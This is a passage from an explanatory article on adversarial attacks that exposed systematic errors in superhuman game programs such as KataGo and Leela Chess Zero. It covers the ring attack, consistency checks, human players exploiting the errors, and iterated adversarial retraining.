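and will probably play it. The estimate is too high if KataGo's own search would find the defence, because the policy network alone does not show what a search would choose. The adversary can simulate KataGo's whole search instead, but this multiplies the cost by the number of visits KataGo uses.

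A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so at first it learns little from wins and losses alone. The team therefore also trained the adversary to predict details such as the ownership of each point, so it could learn even from lost games. The adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a later version each time it won more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs, the team then raised KataGo's search budget in steps to 131,072 visits, usually waiting for a win rate of 75% before the next step.

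### The early pass and the ring

The adversary first learned to make KataGo pass too early. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the areas that KataGo seemed to control. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the automatic scoring gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it did not pass.

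KataGo's early pass was a real blunder under the rules of the match. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, so KataGo would have won a game scored in the usual human way. Some people suggested that it passed early because it had learned to play by human customs. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its options for human-style play, and that it had trained on the scoring rules they used. Wu estimated that these rules, counting close variants, made up between a few per cent and 20% of its training games. The rules are also among the network's inputs.

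The team next changed KataGo's code to prevent it from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The patched version was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it. The early-pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version.

The team then trained a new adversary from random settings against the patched KataGo. It first used the attacks on large groups described earlier, then settled on capturing rings. The finished adversary also beats KataGo without the patch.

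| | Early-pass adversary | Ring adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 92,000 | 1 million |
| Computing time (days on one V100 graphics processor) | 20 | 2,223 |
| Share of the computation used to train KataGo | 0.13% | 14% |
| Wins against KataGo without search | 99.9% | 100% |

The ring adversary needed 14% as much computation as KataGo but less than 2% as many training games as KataGo's 57 million, because generating games against an opponent that searches deeply takes a lot of computation. An earlier version, using 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

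The errors an adversary finds also depend on where its training starts. In another run against the patched KataGo, the team started from an early KataGo network instead of random settings. This adversary won by setting up a standoff called a seki, in which the player who moves first loses stones. The correct choice is to pass, but the patch prevented that. In one example, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to play into the standoff and loses by 25.5. The patch had created this error, and the adversary lost to the original program. One training run can therefore reveal a weakness, but it does not find all of a program's weaknesses.

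### Why beginners beat the adversary

As described earlier, the adversary beats KataGo but loses to people whom KataGo would beat. This shows that it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by being better at Go overall.

The adversary's results against KataGo and against a human novice imply contradictory ratings. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. KataGo is already rated near 4,500 with 512 visits, so the adversary should be above 5,100, more than 1,200 Elo points ahead of the best human. Yet the novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points on the board when playing Black and by 65.5 when playing White.

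The comparison was not quite fair to the adversary, because it still used KataGo's policy network to predict its opponents' moves when it played people. The team doubts that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo. Their claim seems plausible, although they did not test it on people.

### High confidence in lost positions

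KataGo's estimates of its winning chances often stayed above 99% until just before the capture, so they gave almost no warning of these losses. Wang and colleagues measured the error with a standard penalty for forecasts, −ln p, where p is the probability the program gave to the result that occurred. The penalty for a 50% forecast is 0.69 whether the program wins or loses. A program that puts its winning chances at 99% gets a penalty of only 0.01 if it wins but 4.6 if it loses. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's average penalty was well above its self-play level for most of the game, and approached that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

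In some games KataGo's estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. This happened once during a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone in the same place and make threats elsewhere between captures. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. Comparing two networks' estimates could therefore give a warning that KataGo's estimate alone does not, but only if the second network has experience of such positions.

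Testing the forecasts over ordinary games would not reveal the problem either. Suppose KataGo forecasts a 99% chance of winning in each of a large set of positions and wins from exactly 99% of them. If 0.1% of the positions contain a doomed ring and KataGo loses from all of those, the forecasts are still accurate on average, because these losses are part of the expected 1%.

### A lower bound on exploitability

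A successful adversary also puts a number on worst-case strength. Score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and let each side play Black in half the games. If both sides played perfectly and draws were impossible, the average score would be zero, because the same colour would win every time. An opponent that wins a share w of its games scores 2w − 1 on average, so the program's exploitability is at least

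2w − 1

The highest possible value is 1. The ring adversary's win rate of 97.3% gives a lower bound of about 0.95 for KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Wang and colleagues compare their results with parallel work by Timbers and colleagues (2022), who used a similar method to train an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero. That opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits. The corresponding lower bounds on exploitability are 0.8 and 0.3. The copy had never played a person or KataGo, so its strength is uncertain. Wang's team estimated from indirect comparisons that it played at a level between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best human.

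These figures are lower bounds, because a better opponent might win more often. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. The ring adversary trained for 545 million steps and did poorly against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps. If the team had stopped at 450 million, they might have concluded that search protects KataGo from this kind of attack.

### Consistency checks on chess positions

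A tester can also find errors without beating the program. Some pairs of positions must have the same true value, even if nobody knows what it is. If a program estimates the two positions at a and b, and both are really worth y, then

|a − y| + |b − y| ≥ |a − b|

so at least one of the estimates is wrong by half the difference or more. The comparison does not show which.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, applies this idea to Leela Chess Zero with 400 search steps. The researchers used four checks:

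- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights should not change its value.
- Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with the player to move, should not change the value for that player.
- When a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the value.
- Playing the program's own recommended move should hardly change its estimate.

The last three checks used 400,000 positions from a database of chess games. For the rotation and reflection checks, the researchers generated 200,000 random positions without pawns, because such positions are rare in games between masters. The table shows how often the estimates differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

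| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0% |

The rates for rotations and reflections are not directly comparable with the others, because the researchers applied seven transformations to each board and recorded the largest difference. Still, about 180 of these positions produced differences of more than 0.5, so Leela Chess Zero misjudged at least one version of each by more than 0.25.

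A wrong estimate sometimes leads to a wrong move. In one position from a master game, Leela Chess Zero recommended a rook move and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force mate.

Using eight times as many search steps made these failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. On a log-log plot, the number of failures falls in a nearly straight line as the search budget grows. If this trend continued, making failures ten times rarer would take between 13 and 78 times as much search.

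The researchers also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the positions with the largest gaps. Leela Chess Zero used 1,600 search steps in this test. Gaps above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of the algorithm's positions, but small gaps were less common in the algorithm's positions. Like an adversary, the algorithm is good at finding severe failures but poor at measuring how common failures are.

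### How far consistency goes

Stockfish fails such checks too, but deeper search seems to help it more. Hu and colleagues summarise two studies. Méndez and colleagues tested more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation they checked. Martin and colleagues reproduced these results at the original search depth of ten moves, five by each side. They found the engine much more consistent when they used deeper searches, positions from real games and other versions of Stockfish. They also report that every position has a depth beyond which the deviations disappear. Many of the original failures may therefore come from stopping the search too early.

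Hu's team applied similar checks to six language models, which are much worse at evaluating chess positions. The most accurate model's evaluations differed from Stockfish's by an average of about 3.3 pawns. The team also tested the models on 500 pairs of positions without pawns, where the second position was the first rotated by 180 degrees. No model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the pairs. The team had first discarded pairs that Stockfish scored too differently, so the test measures only the models' inconsistency.

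A program can pass a consistency check and still be wrong. Rotating the board would probably not expose KataGo's ring error, because the network is likely to overrate the ring in every orientation. Wang's team studied KataGo's activations using pairs of boards, one with a complete ring and one without. These pairs are more revealing, but a tester has to suspect rings before building such a pair.

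Lan and colleagues (2022) used a related comparison when they found that two added moves made KataGo play badly. They used KataGo with 800 visits to judge whether the moves had changed the position's value. This method can expose mistakes that more search corrects, but it misses errors that the deeper search shares.

### Which methods detect random lapses

Trained adversaries are poorly suited to finding random lapses. If a program errs once in 1,000 games whatever its opponent does, no strategy makes the error more likely, so an adversary learns little from its occasional lucky wins. When some positions do make lapses more likely, an adversary can learn to seek them out, but only if the increase is large enough to noticeably raise its win rate.

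When researchers checked Leela Chess Zero for consistency, they set the program to give the same answer every time, which ruled out random lapses. To separate random from systematic errors in language models' answers to forecasting questions, they asked the same question four times with identical wording and compared the results with those for reworded questions. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the serious inconsistencies. A tester could do the same with a Go program by having it search one position several times and then search rotations of that position.

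Repetition can reveal any lapse, but rarer lapses take many more replays. If a blunder has probability p in each replay, a tester needs about 3/p replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is about 30 replays when p is 10% and 3,000 when p is 0.1%.

Rare errors are easier to see in positions that require a long series of correct replies. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo fails so often in the position with separate black groups because Black needs such a series to answer every threat. If the win took 20 correct replies and White punished every error, a 2.5% chance of error on each reply would lose Black 40% of the games, the share that KataGo lost as Black. A test of single replies would find the program correct 97.5% of the time.

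Program logs can reveal some lapses after a single game. If a log records both the move the search selected and the move the program played, it will immediately show a mismatch like the one Campbell described. This would catch a failure to play the selected move, but not a search that selected the wrong move by chance.

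## Whether human players can exploit the errors

The adversarial program trained against KataGo needed about a million training games to find its attack, but a person can use a weakness once a program has found it. The player has to know which kind of position the opposing program misjudges, steer the game into one, keep it from detecting the threat while it can still respond, and turn its mistake into a win.

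A Go program defends a group when its search finds a sequence of moves that kills the group. Odd play by the opponent does not make it more cautious. A player can keep the program from defending by making such sequences longer than the search can follow, or by making them depend on moves to which the policy network assigns a very low probability.

### What a person can do with a random lapse

A player can learn a systematic error and aim for a position where it occurs. If lapses are random, the player can only wait for one, try to make them more likely, or replay a game in which one occurred.

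Waiting for a program to lose through random error takes a very long time. If a program makes a losing mistake at random in 1 game in 1,000, and a person has no other way to win, the person has a 9.5% chance of winning at least one of 100 games and needs 693 games for an even chance. The person also has to recognise the mistake and exploit it. Mistakes that lose the program points but not the game don't help.

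Mirror Go is a waiting strategy in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Wang and colleagues report that it can occasionally beat Go programs, which usually aren't trained against it. It doesn't work consistently, because over a long game the program has many chances to find a good move that also breaks the symmetry.

Complicating the game can raise the program's error rate, but it raises the person's too. Suppose that in a very complicated fight the program blunders 10% of the time and the person 60%, independently, and that the person wins only if the program blunders and the person doesn't. The person then wins 4% of games. That is much better than 1 in 1,000, so a player who is losing anyway should take the gamble, although it will usually fail.

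Of these methods, only replaying a won game can exploit the same lapse repeatedly, and it works only if the program repeats its own moves. A program that repeats its earlier move with 95% probability on each turn will follow a 60-turn sequence to the end in only 4.6% of attempts. The method therefore works much better against deterministic engines, such as the weak chess bots on Lichess, than against a Go program that varies its play.

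People have one lasting advantage over a fixed program, because they can play it many times and adjust their strategy while it stays the same. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to treat the ratings of bots on public servers with caution.

### The ring attack step by step

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the attack on KataGo as steps a strong player can follow. The player starts by making a small group inside the program's territory, with barely enough room to live. The program surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring.

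The player then loosely surrounds the ring. These outer stones don't need two eyes, as long as they stop the ring from breaking out to the rest of the board. A player can also start with stones that look dead in an area the program controls and surround the ring later.

Next the player fills the ring's liberties. The recipe calls for starting this even when the player may seem too far behind to win the race to capture, because the program will probably play elsewhere. The player has to answer some of the program's moves because they make threats, but can ignore many of the others.

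Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, used this method against several programs. The table lists the move numbers at which each stage appears in his published games.

| Opponent | Trap begun | Ring surrounded | Ring captured or beyond saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | 41 | 133 | 237 |
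| JBXKata005, with nine extra stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

In each game, the program had more than 20 turns between the last two stages, although the final turns came too late to help. In the even game against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on the Go server KGS, the ring could already no longer be saved at move 189, though it still had several liberties.

The game against KataGo shows how a player can steer a program even though the program chooses half the moves. The player can set up positions in which the moves they need from the program really are good locally. By move 95, Pelrine had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring.

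Pelrine also took risks that would make little sense against a person. At move 95 of the Leela Zero game, he surrounded the ring instead of playing a safer connecting move. Leela Zero could then have survived by capturing one of the surrounding groups. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement had many defects, and the program could easily have made its group live or captured key stones, but it did neither. His attack depended on judging accurately what the program would miss, because the position often gave it a way out.

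Capturing the ring does not always win the game. The program takes territory elsewhere while the player prepares the trap, so the player also has to secure enough of the rest of the board to win after the capture. This is harder when the program starts with nine extra stones.

### How people and the adversary execute it differently

Pelrine learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then played without help from a program. Unlike the adversary, he could not simulate KataGo's replies or learn from a large number of games against each opponent. He had to recognise the kind of position where the attack would work and figure out for himself how to reach it.

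Experienced players who have watched both the adversary and humans attack say that the adversary is better at the set-up. It has learned which moves a particular network tends to choose, so it can leave openings that this network is unlikely to use. Most people have practised much less, and the program they are playing more often disrupts their plan by accident. Human players try to give any opponent fewer ways to disrupt the plan, which probably makes their method easier to transfer to other programs.

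Once people have a winning position, they usually close off every escape, whereas the adversary often leaves one open. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits per move. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the stones. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, often with moves that were also normal ways to finish a game it was winning comfortably.

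### Pelrine's results and who has repeated them

The Financial Times first reported Pelrine's wins in February 2023, under the headline *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*. It said he had won 14 of 15 games without direct computer support. Wang and colleagues give the same score for his games against JBXKata005, which was then the strongest bot available on KGS and had no connection with their team. Their statement that Pelrine won over 90% of his games refers to this result, so the two figures are not separate evidence.

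He won 14 of 15 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval for his win rate of 68% to nearly 100%. Even 68% would be extraordinary against a program that professionals can hardly ever beat. His record also suggests that he could carry out the whole attack reliably. If steering, avoiding detection and converting were equally difficult, he would need to succeed at each about 98% of the time to win that often.

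Pelrine gave JBXKata005 three, five and nine extra stones and won every time, although nine stones should be enough for a professional to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, so a weak search setting does not explain his wins.

He is a strong amateur. The Financial Times places him one level below the top amateur ranking. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* calls him the second-ranked amateur in the United States, which looks like a misreading of the same description. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that he was a 6-dan amateur when he was active, roughly comparable to an international master in chess. That level is far above most club players but clearly below the professionals whom KataGo beats.

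According to Wang and colleagues, other players have reproduced the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, another open Go program. A member of the team also pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine handicap stones. These reports make it unlikely that the method depends on a special talent of Pelrine's, but they don't include how often the other players failed. KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022, so Pelrine's win rate is not a reliable estimate of the rate against current versions.

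It is less clear how strong a player needs to be. Pelrine told the Financial Times that the strategy was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, and that an intermediate player could use it. The explainer tells readers that they probably can't. Both are judgements by people who know the game well, not results of a trial with players of different levels. A player must at least be able to keep a group alive and prevent a large ring from escaping. Experienced amateurs ordinarily have those skills, but a beginner may well lack them.

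According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, Pelrine distracted KataGo with moves in other corners while he completed the encirclement, which a human opponent would easily have spotted. This works because KataGo compares moves by their estimated value. If it already rates the ring as safe, it values even a small gain in a corner above a defensive move.

### Anti-computer play in chess

Chess players looked for ways to exploit computers long before the ring attack. Older engines calculated short tactics very accurately but evaluated slow plans poorly, so their opponents blocked the pawns and manoeuvred behind them. In the third game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov opened by moving his queen's pawn one square. This took the machine out of its prepared openings, but the game was a draw.

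Hikaru Nakamura's 2008 blitz game against the engine Rybka is a better example of a complete exploit. Nakamura blocked the position and moved his pieces back and forth. Rybka had more material and evaluated itself as ahead, so it avoided a draw under the fifty-move rule by opening the position to its own disadvantage. Nakamura eventually won after more than 250 moves. Waiting worked because the rule forced a decision that Rybka would predictably get wrong, whereas it would have brought only a draw if Rybka's errors had been random.

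Blocking the board works only if the engine misjudges blocked positions, and it became less useful as engines searched deeper and evaluated positions better. It also removes many of the player's own chances to win.

### Repairs between sessions in poker

A weakness is of little use to human players if the program's makers can repair it before the next game. In January 2017, four professionals played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. The professionals looked for weaknesses together and compared notes in the evenings.

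*Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program that had prepared its strategy for a simplified game with a limited choice of bet sizes. Early in a hand, it treated an unusual bet as if it were a nearby size it had prepared for, so an opponent could look for sizes where this approximation worked badly. Each night, the program calculated new responses to some of the sizes its professional opponents had been using, starting with those where the gaps in its strategy mattered most.

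The professionals lost about 1.77 million chips in total, an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). They could discover a weakness and choose bets that led to situations where it appeared, but they had little time to profit from it. Luck made this even harder, because a poker player may need thousands of hands to tell a profitable bet size from a run of good cards, whereas a Go player sees immediately that a large ring of stones has been captured.

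A shorter test involved Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General Search Techniques without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brian Hu Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes the program. Obscuro scored 16 points out of 20 against the top-ranked human player, who could study the first ten games overnight before playing the rest.

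Ten games are enough to notice a habit that appears in most of them, but a weakness that affects 1 game in 100 has less than a 10% chance of appearing even once in that many games. Obscuro also chooses some of its moves at random, as good play with hidden information requires, so its opponent could not count on replaying a won game. The match is good evidence that Obscuro is strong in ordinary play, but weak evidence that nobody could exploit it with more preparation.

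### Shin Jin-seo's wins with two extra stones

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. He started every game with two handicap stones, worth about 18 points. Before the match, Son reports, Shin said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" but that he would be the favourite with three stones. He planned to avoid fighting and protect the lead.

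KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If these variations are visits, that is about 200 times as many as the 2022 network needed to surpass the best humans.

Shin lost the first game. On its second move, KataGo approached a corner from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless. Kasparov had tried to do the same to Deep Blue. Shin later tried to split KataGo's stones with move 103, and the estimated odds swung in KataGo's favour for the first time.

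In the second game, Shin wanted to leave KataGo fewer places to catch up. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes how he steered into a long opening sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves. The Guangzhou report identifies the sequence as the Flying Dagger. KataGo has trained specially on this opening, but Shin's plan did not depend on it making a mistake there.

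He did fight once, when a battle began in the centre. He checked the clock, saw that he had time to calculate, and cut a large white group in two with move 102. His estimated winning chances fell to 89% at one stage, but he won by 4.5 points. In the third game, his estimated chances never fell below 95%, and he won by 11.5 points, The Korea Times reports.

Shin won these games by making few enough mistakes to keep the advantage he started with, so his wins do not show that KataGo blundered. White almost certainly starts a two-stone game in a lost position, and so has no win to throw away. By the published estimates, KataGo never took the lead in either of the games it lost.

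He did notice that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind, which may help a human opponent. If every move loses against perfect play, choosing a quiet one is not a mistake in the sense used here, but it can waste a real chance against a person who might go wrong in a complicated fight. Shin could benefit from this habit only because the handicap put him ahead.

The ability to exploit a program's errors is distinct from playing strength. Shin is a much stronger player than Pelrine, yet he needed to receive two stones and said afterwards that he could not be sure of winning consistently even with them. Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won, because he had a specific error to aim for. The programs and conditions differed, but hardly enough to explain such a gap.

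The Guangzhou report also suggests why strong players might not find that error themselves. According to the report, human opponents almost always assume that a program has an answer ready when it ignores a group that is not yet alive. That assumption is usually sensible, but KataGo may have no answer when a ring is threatened.

### Ke Jie's advice to play badly

Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, claimed in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. The source is *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-submitted item on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. It reports that Ke said the player makes messy moves, draws the program into following them and gradually wears it down, even after giving it nine handicap stones. He called this a bug and not a win by real strength.

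Ke was probably describing the ring attack or something close to it. He said that researchers had first used a very weak program to beat a strong one and that people then copied the weak program. Pelrine had already won with a nine-stone handicap. The item gives no games or opponents against which to check the claim, and it does not say that Ke himself had beaten a current program.

The advice to play badly is wrong if taken literally. Wang and colleagues tested simple programs that placed stones at random, around the edge of the board, in a spiral, or as a mirror image of KataGo's moves. The edge strategy did best, winning 45% of games as White when KataGo played without search, but none of the strategies worked well once KataGo used even four visits per move. The ring attack looks foolish for much of the game, but its odd moves prepare a particular capture.

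Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug in 2017. He may be right, since several programs built on DeepMind's methods share the weakness, but outsiders cannot test the claim.

### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes one side in a dispute about what these defeats mean. Its author had earlier described Go as "unsolved". Commenters objected that Go had never been solved, since a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known. The author changed the title but maintained that people should talk about Go more like StarCraft, a strategy video game, than like chess.

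Another commenter questioned whether a human had really beaten KataGo, because the strategy came from a program trained with up to 14% of KataGo's computation. The author compared this to ordinary preparation. A chess player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a refutation of one of his openings and wins with it has still beaten Carlsen. The commenter replied that this would be less clear if the player had queried an exact simulation of Carlsen millions of times. The objection affects how much credit Pelrine deserves, but he chose his own moves and beat JBXKata005 under the normal rules.

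The people closest to the work have qualified the word "superhuman". Adam Gleave, one of the leaders of the attack on KataGo, says in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his team has started to call such systems "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Both descriptions fit the evidence. Shin's need for a handicap supports the view that KataGo is stronger than the best people in ordinary games, but Pelrine's results show that a person could reliably beat the KataGo bot he played.

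Human players also have serious weaknesses, but they can adjust after a defeat. Shin changed his opening two days after KataGo upset his preparation. A professional who lost a large ring of stones to an amateur would presumably watch for rings in the next game. JBXKata005 lost 14 of 15 games to Pelrine, and a program with a fixed network cannot learn from such losses until someone retrains it.

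## Whether further training removes systematic errors

Retraining KataGo after an attack is meant to fix the weakness, but it also tests whether the network learns a general rule about rings or only the new examples. If it learns the rule, it should cope with rings it has never seen. Otherwise, an attacker should still be able to beat it with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues point out that a human amateur can almost always defend against the ring attacks they found. In most versions, the amateur only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. The small group has few liberties, and the opponent cannot save it.

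### KataGo's training on ring positions

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from handwritten positions based on the ring adversary's strategy. Go players on the internet then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. Adding positions with these rings raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

The repair sharply reduced the win rate of the original adversary, which it was designed to counter, although this took several hundred million training steps. Tseng and colleagues report that the repaired program never lost to that adversary.

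Wang's team then continued training the original adversary, this time against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had trained on ring positions for five months. The adversary's extra training would have taken about 1,150 days on one V100 graphics processor. It then won 47% of games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits per move. The original adversary had won 97% against the unrepaired network with the same number of visits, so the repair had made the attack less reliable but had not taught KataGo to handle rings in general.

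### A gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which had trained on ring positions for a year. To encourage a new kind of attack, they started one adversary from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings. The new adversary won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits. The team estimates that this KataGo network needs only 64 visits to surpass the best humans.

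The adversary won without using rings. At the critical moment, KataGo adds a stone next to one that the adversary can already threaten, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but here that would recreate the board from before KataGo added its stone, which the superko rule forbids to prevent endless repetition. The adversary arranges its stones so that one of its dead groups comes back to life when KataGo can't recapture. KataGo has no reason to offer the stones, since the exchange wouldn't help it even without superko.

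In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the study, Wu calls this a blind spot two or three moves long in both the policy and value networks. The superko rule almost never changes the right move, and ordinary games contain similar shapes where the gift is harmless. When Wu changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from the harmless cases. Because the trap is short, search finds it more easily than it finds a threatened ring, and the attack becomes less effective at high visit counts.

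The training on rings probably did not cause this weakness, because Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the adversary's positions. The training had left an unrelated weakness in place, and an adversary found it using only 6% as much computation as KataGo.

### A larger ring

Rings also remained a problem for the December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues trained the May 2023 adversary further against a series of newer KataGo networks, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The team suspects it had to be this specific because KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that worked.

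In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200.

The team then trained the May 2023 adversary further, this time against the May 2024 network. The retrained adversary built a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

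| KataGo network attacked with rings | Time spent training on ring positions | Extra training for the adversary (V100 days) | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 75% | 56% |

The rising win rates do not mean that KataGo became easier to beat, because the last two adversaries both built on the one in the first row, and the large-ring adversary seems to have found a better attack. It won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against that network. The adversary that was trained to beat that network won only 27%.

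The small amount of computation used for the last attack is more informative. The extra 293 days of training took 0.7% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network, or 9% if we include all the adversary's earlier training. The adversary's win rate was still rising when the team stopped.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu added attacks to KataGo's training only after someone had found them, and he used few examples. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a program would become robust if it kept training against new attacks. They began with KataGo's unrepaired 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved program.

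The program played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The team chose this mixture because, in preliminary tests, using much more data from the adversary often made the program considerably weaker at ordinary Go, and using much less made it learn the defence more slowly. Even with this mixture, the final program won only 34% of games against the original 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, a deficit of about 115 Elo points.

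The program soon learned to beat each adversary and could still beat the earlier ones, but the adversaries kept finding new rings. Some put a living group inside the ring, some a very large group, and others a group involved in one or more ko fights. The ninth adversary used a small diamond of stones. For a human player, these variations are about equally hard to defend against.

The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary and all its predecessors took 26% as much computation as training the program.

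The team also trained two adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One started from the early version that did not yet capture rings, but still ended up capturing them. It gets the program to build bamboo joints, which are two parallel pairs of stones separated by two empty points. A bamboo joint is normally a secure connection, because if the opponent plays in one of the empty points, the owner can play in the other. In one game described on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the first joint appears at move 24, and a large ring has formed by move 102. The adversary later threatens to cut a joint, and the program connects it. The connecting stone fills the ring's last liberty, so the adversary captures the ring. The program could have saved itself by capturing one of the many adversary stones with only one liberty left.

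| Attack on the final program | Computation compared with the program's | Wins at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Bamboo-joint adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Adversary that passes on its first few moves | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The two new adversaries did poorly once the program searched more, so the nine rounds seem to have given it some protection. But a program that resists one adversary can still lose to another. The ninth adversary beat all the programs that the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight had trained on, even at high visit counts, although those earlier adversaries had struggled against them.

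### Which attacks people can repeat

Pelrine had already beaten unrepaired programs by hand. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could repeat several of the new attacks, including the large-ring attack on the December 2023 network and the ring attack on their transformer-based program.

It is less clear how well this works against a repaired program with a normal amount of search. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game from March 2024 in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network in 223 moves. KataGo was playing without search, so the game is much weaker evidence than his earlier wins against programs that used search. The site adds that higher visit counts require more precision, which people find hard to learn.

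### The losses that remain after a repair

Training against a known attack rarely reduced losses to zero. The May 2024 network still lost 3% of its games against the ring adversary whose positions it had trained on. It lost none of its 200 games against the gift adversary, but its true loss rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

The nine-round experiment produced similar figures. With 256 visits, the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary, but seldom all of them. In the last round, the team trained it for longer, the equivalent of 85 days on one V100. Its win rate rose from 49% to 74% with eight visits but stayed at around 97% with 300.

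Repair may therefore have turned a nearly certain failure into a random lapse, or the program may now handle most rings correctly and still fail nearly every time on a few. Either could produce the same win rate. Suppose an adversary sets up 100 different rings and the program loses three of them. Replaying each of the three lost positions ten times should produce about one more blunder if the chance of a blunder is 3% for every ring, but 30 if the program always fails on those three rings. Nobody appears to have published this test for a repaired program.

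The later attacks favour the second explanation. If the program's errors were spread evenly over all rings, an adversary could not win more often by choosing a different ring. The large-ring adversary did win more often this way, with 75% of games at 4,096 visits. This is not conclusive, because the positions behind the remaining 3% may be unrelated to the ones the large-ring adversary found. But it does show that the repaired network still lost most of the time against some rings.

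Further training can thus make an error rarer without making it random. Before the training, a large ring in danger was enough to predict that KataGo would make a mistake. Afterwards, an accurate description of the error also has to include the ring's size and the shape of the group inside it. A person watching ordinary games would find this pattern harder to recognise and might take the remaining errors for lapses, although an adversary can still cause them on purpose.

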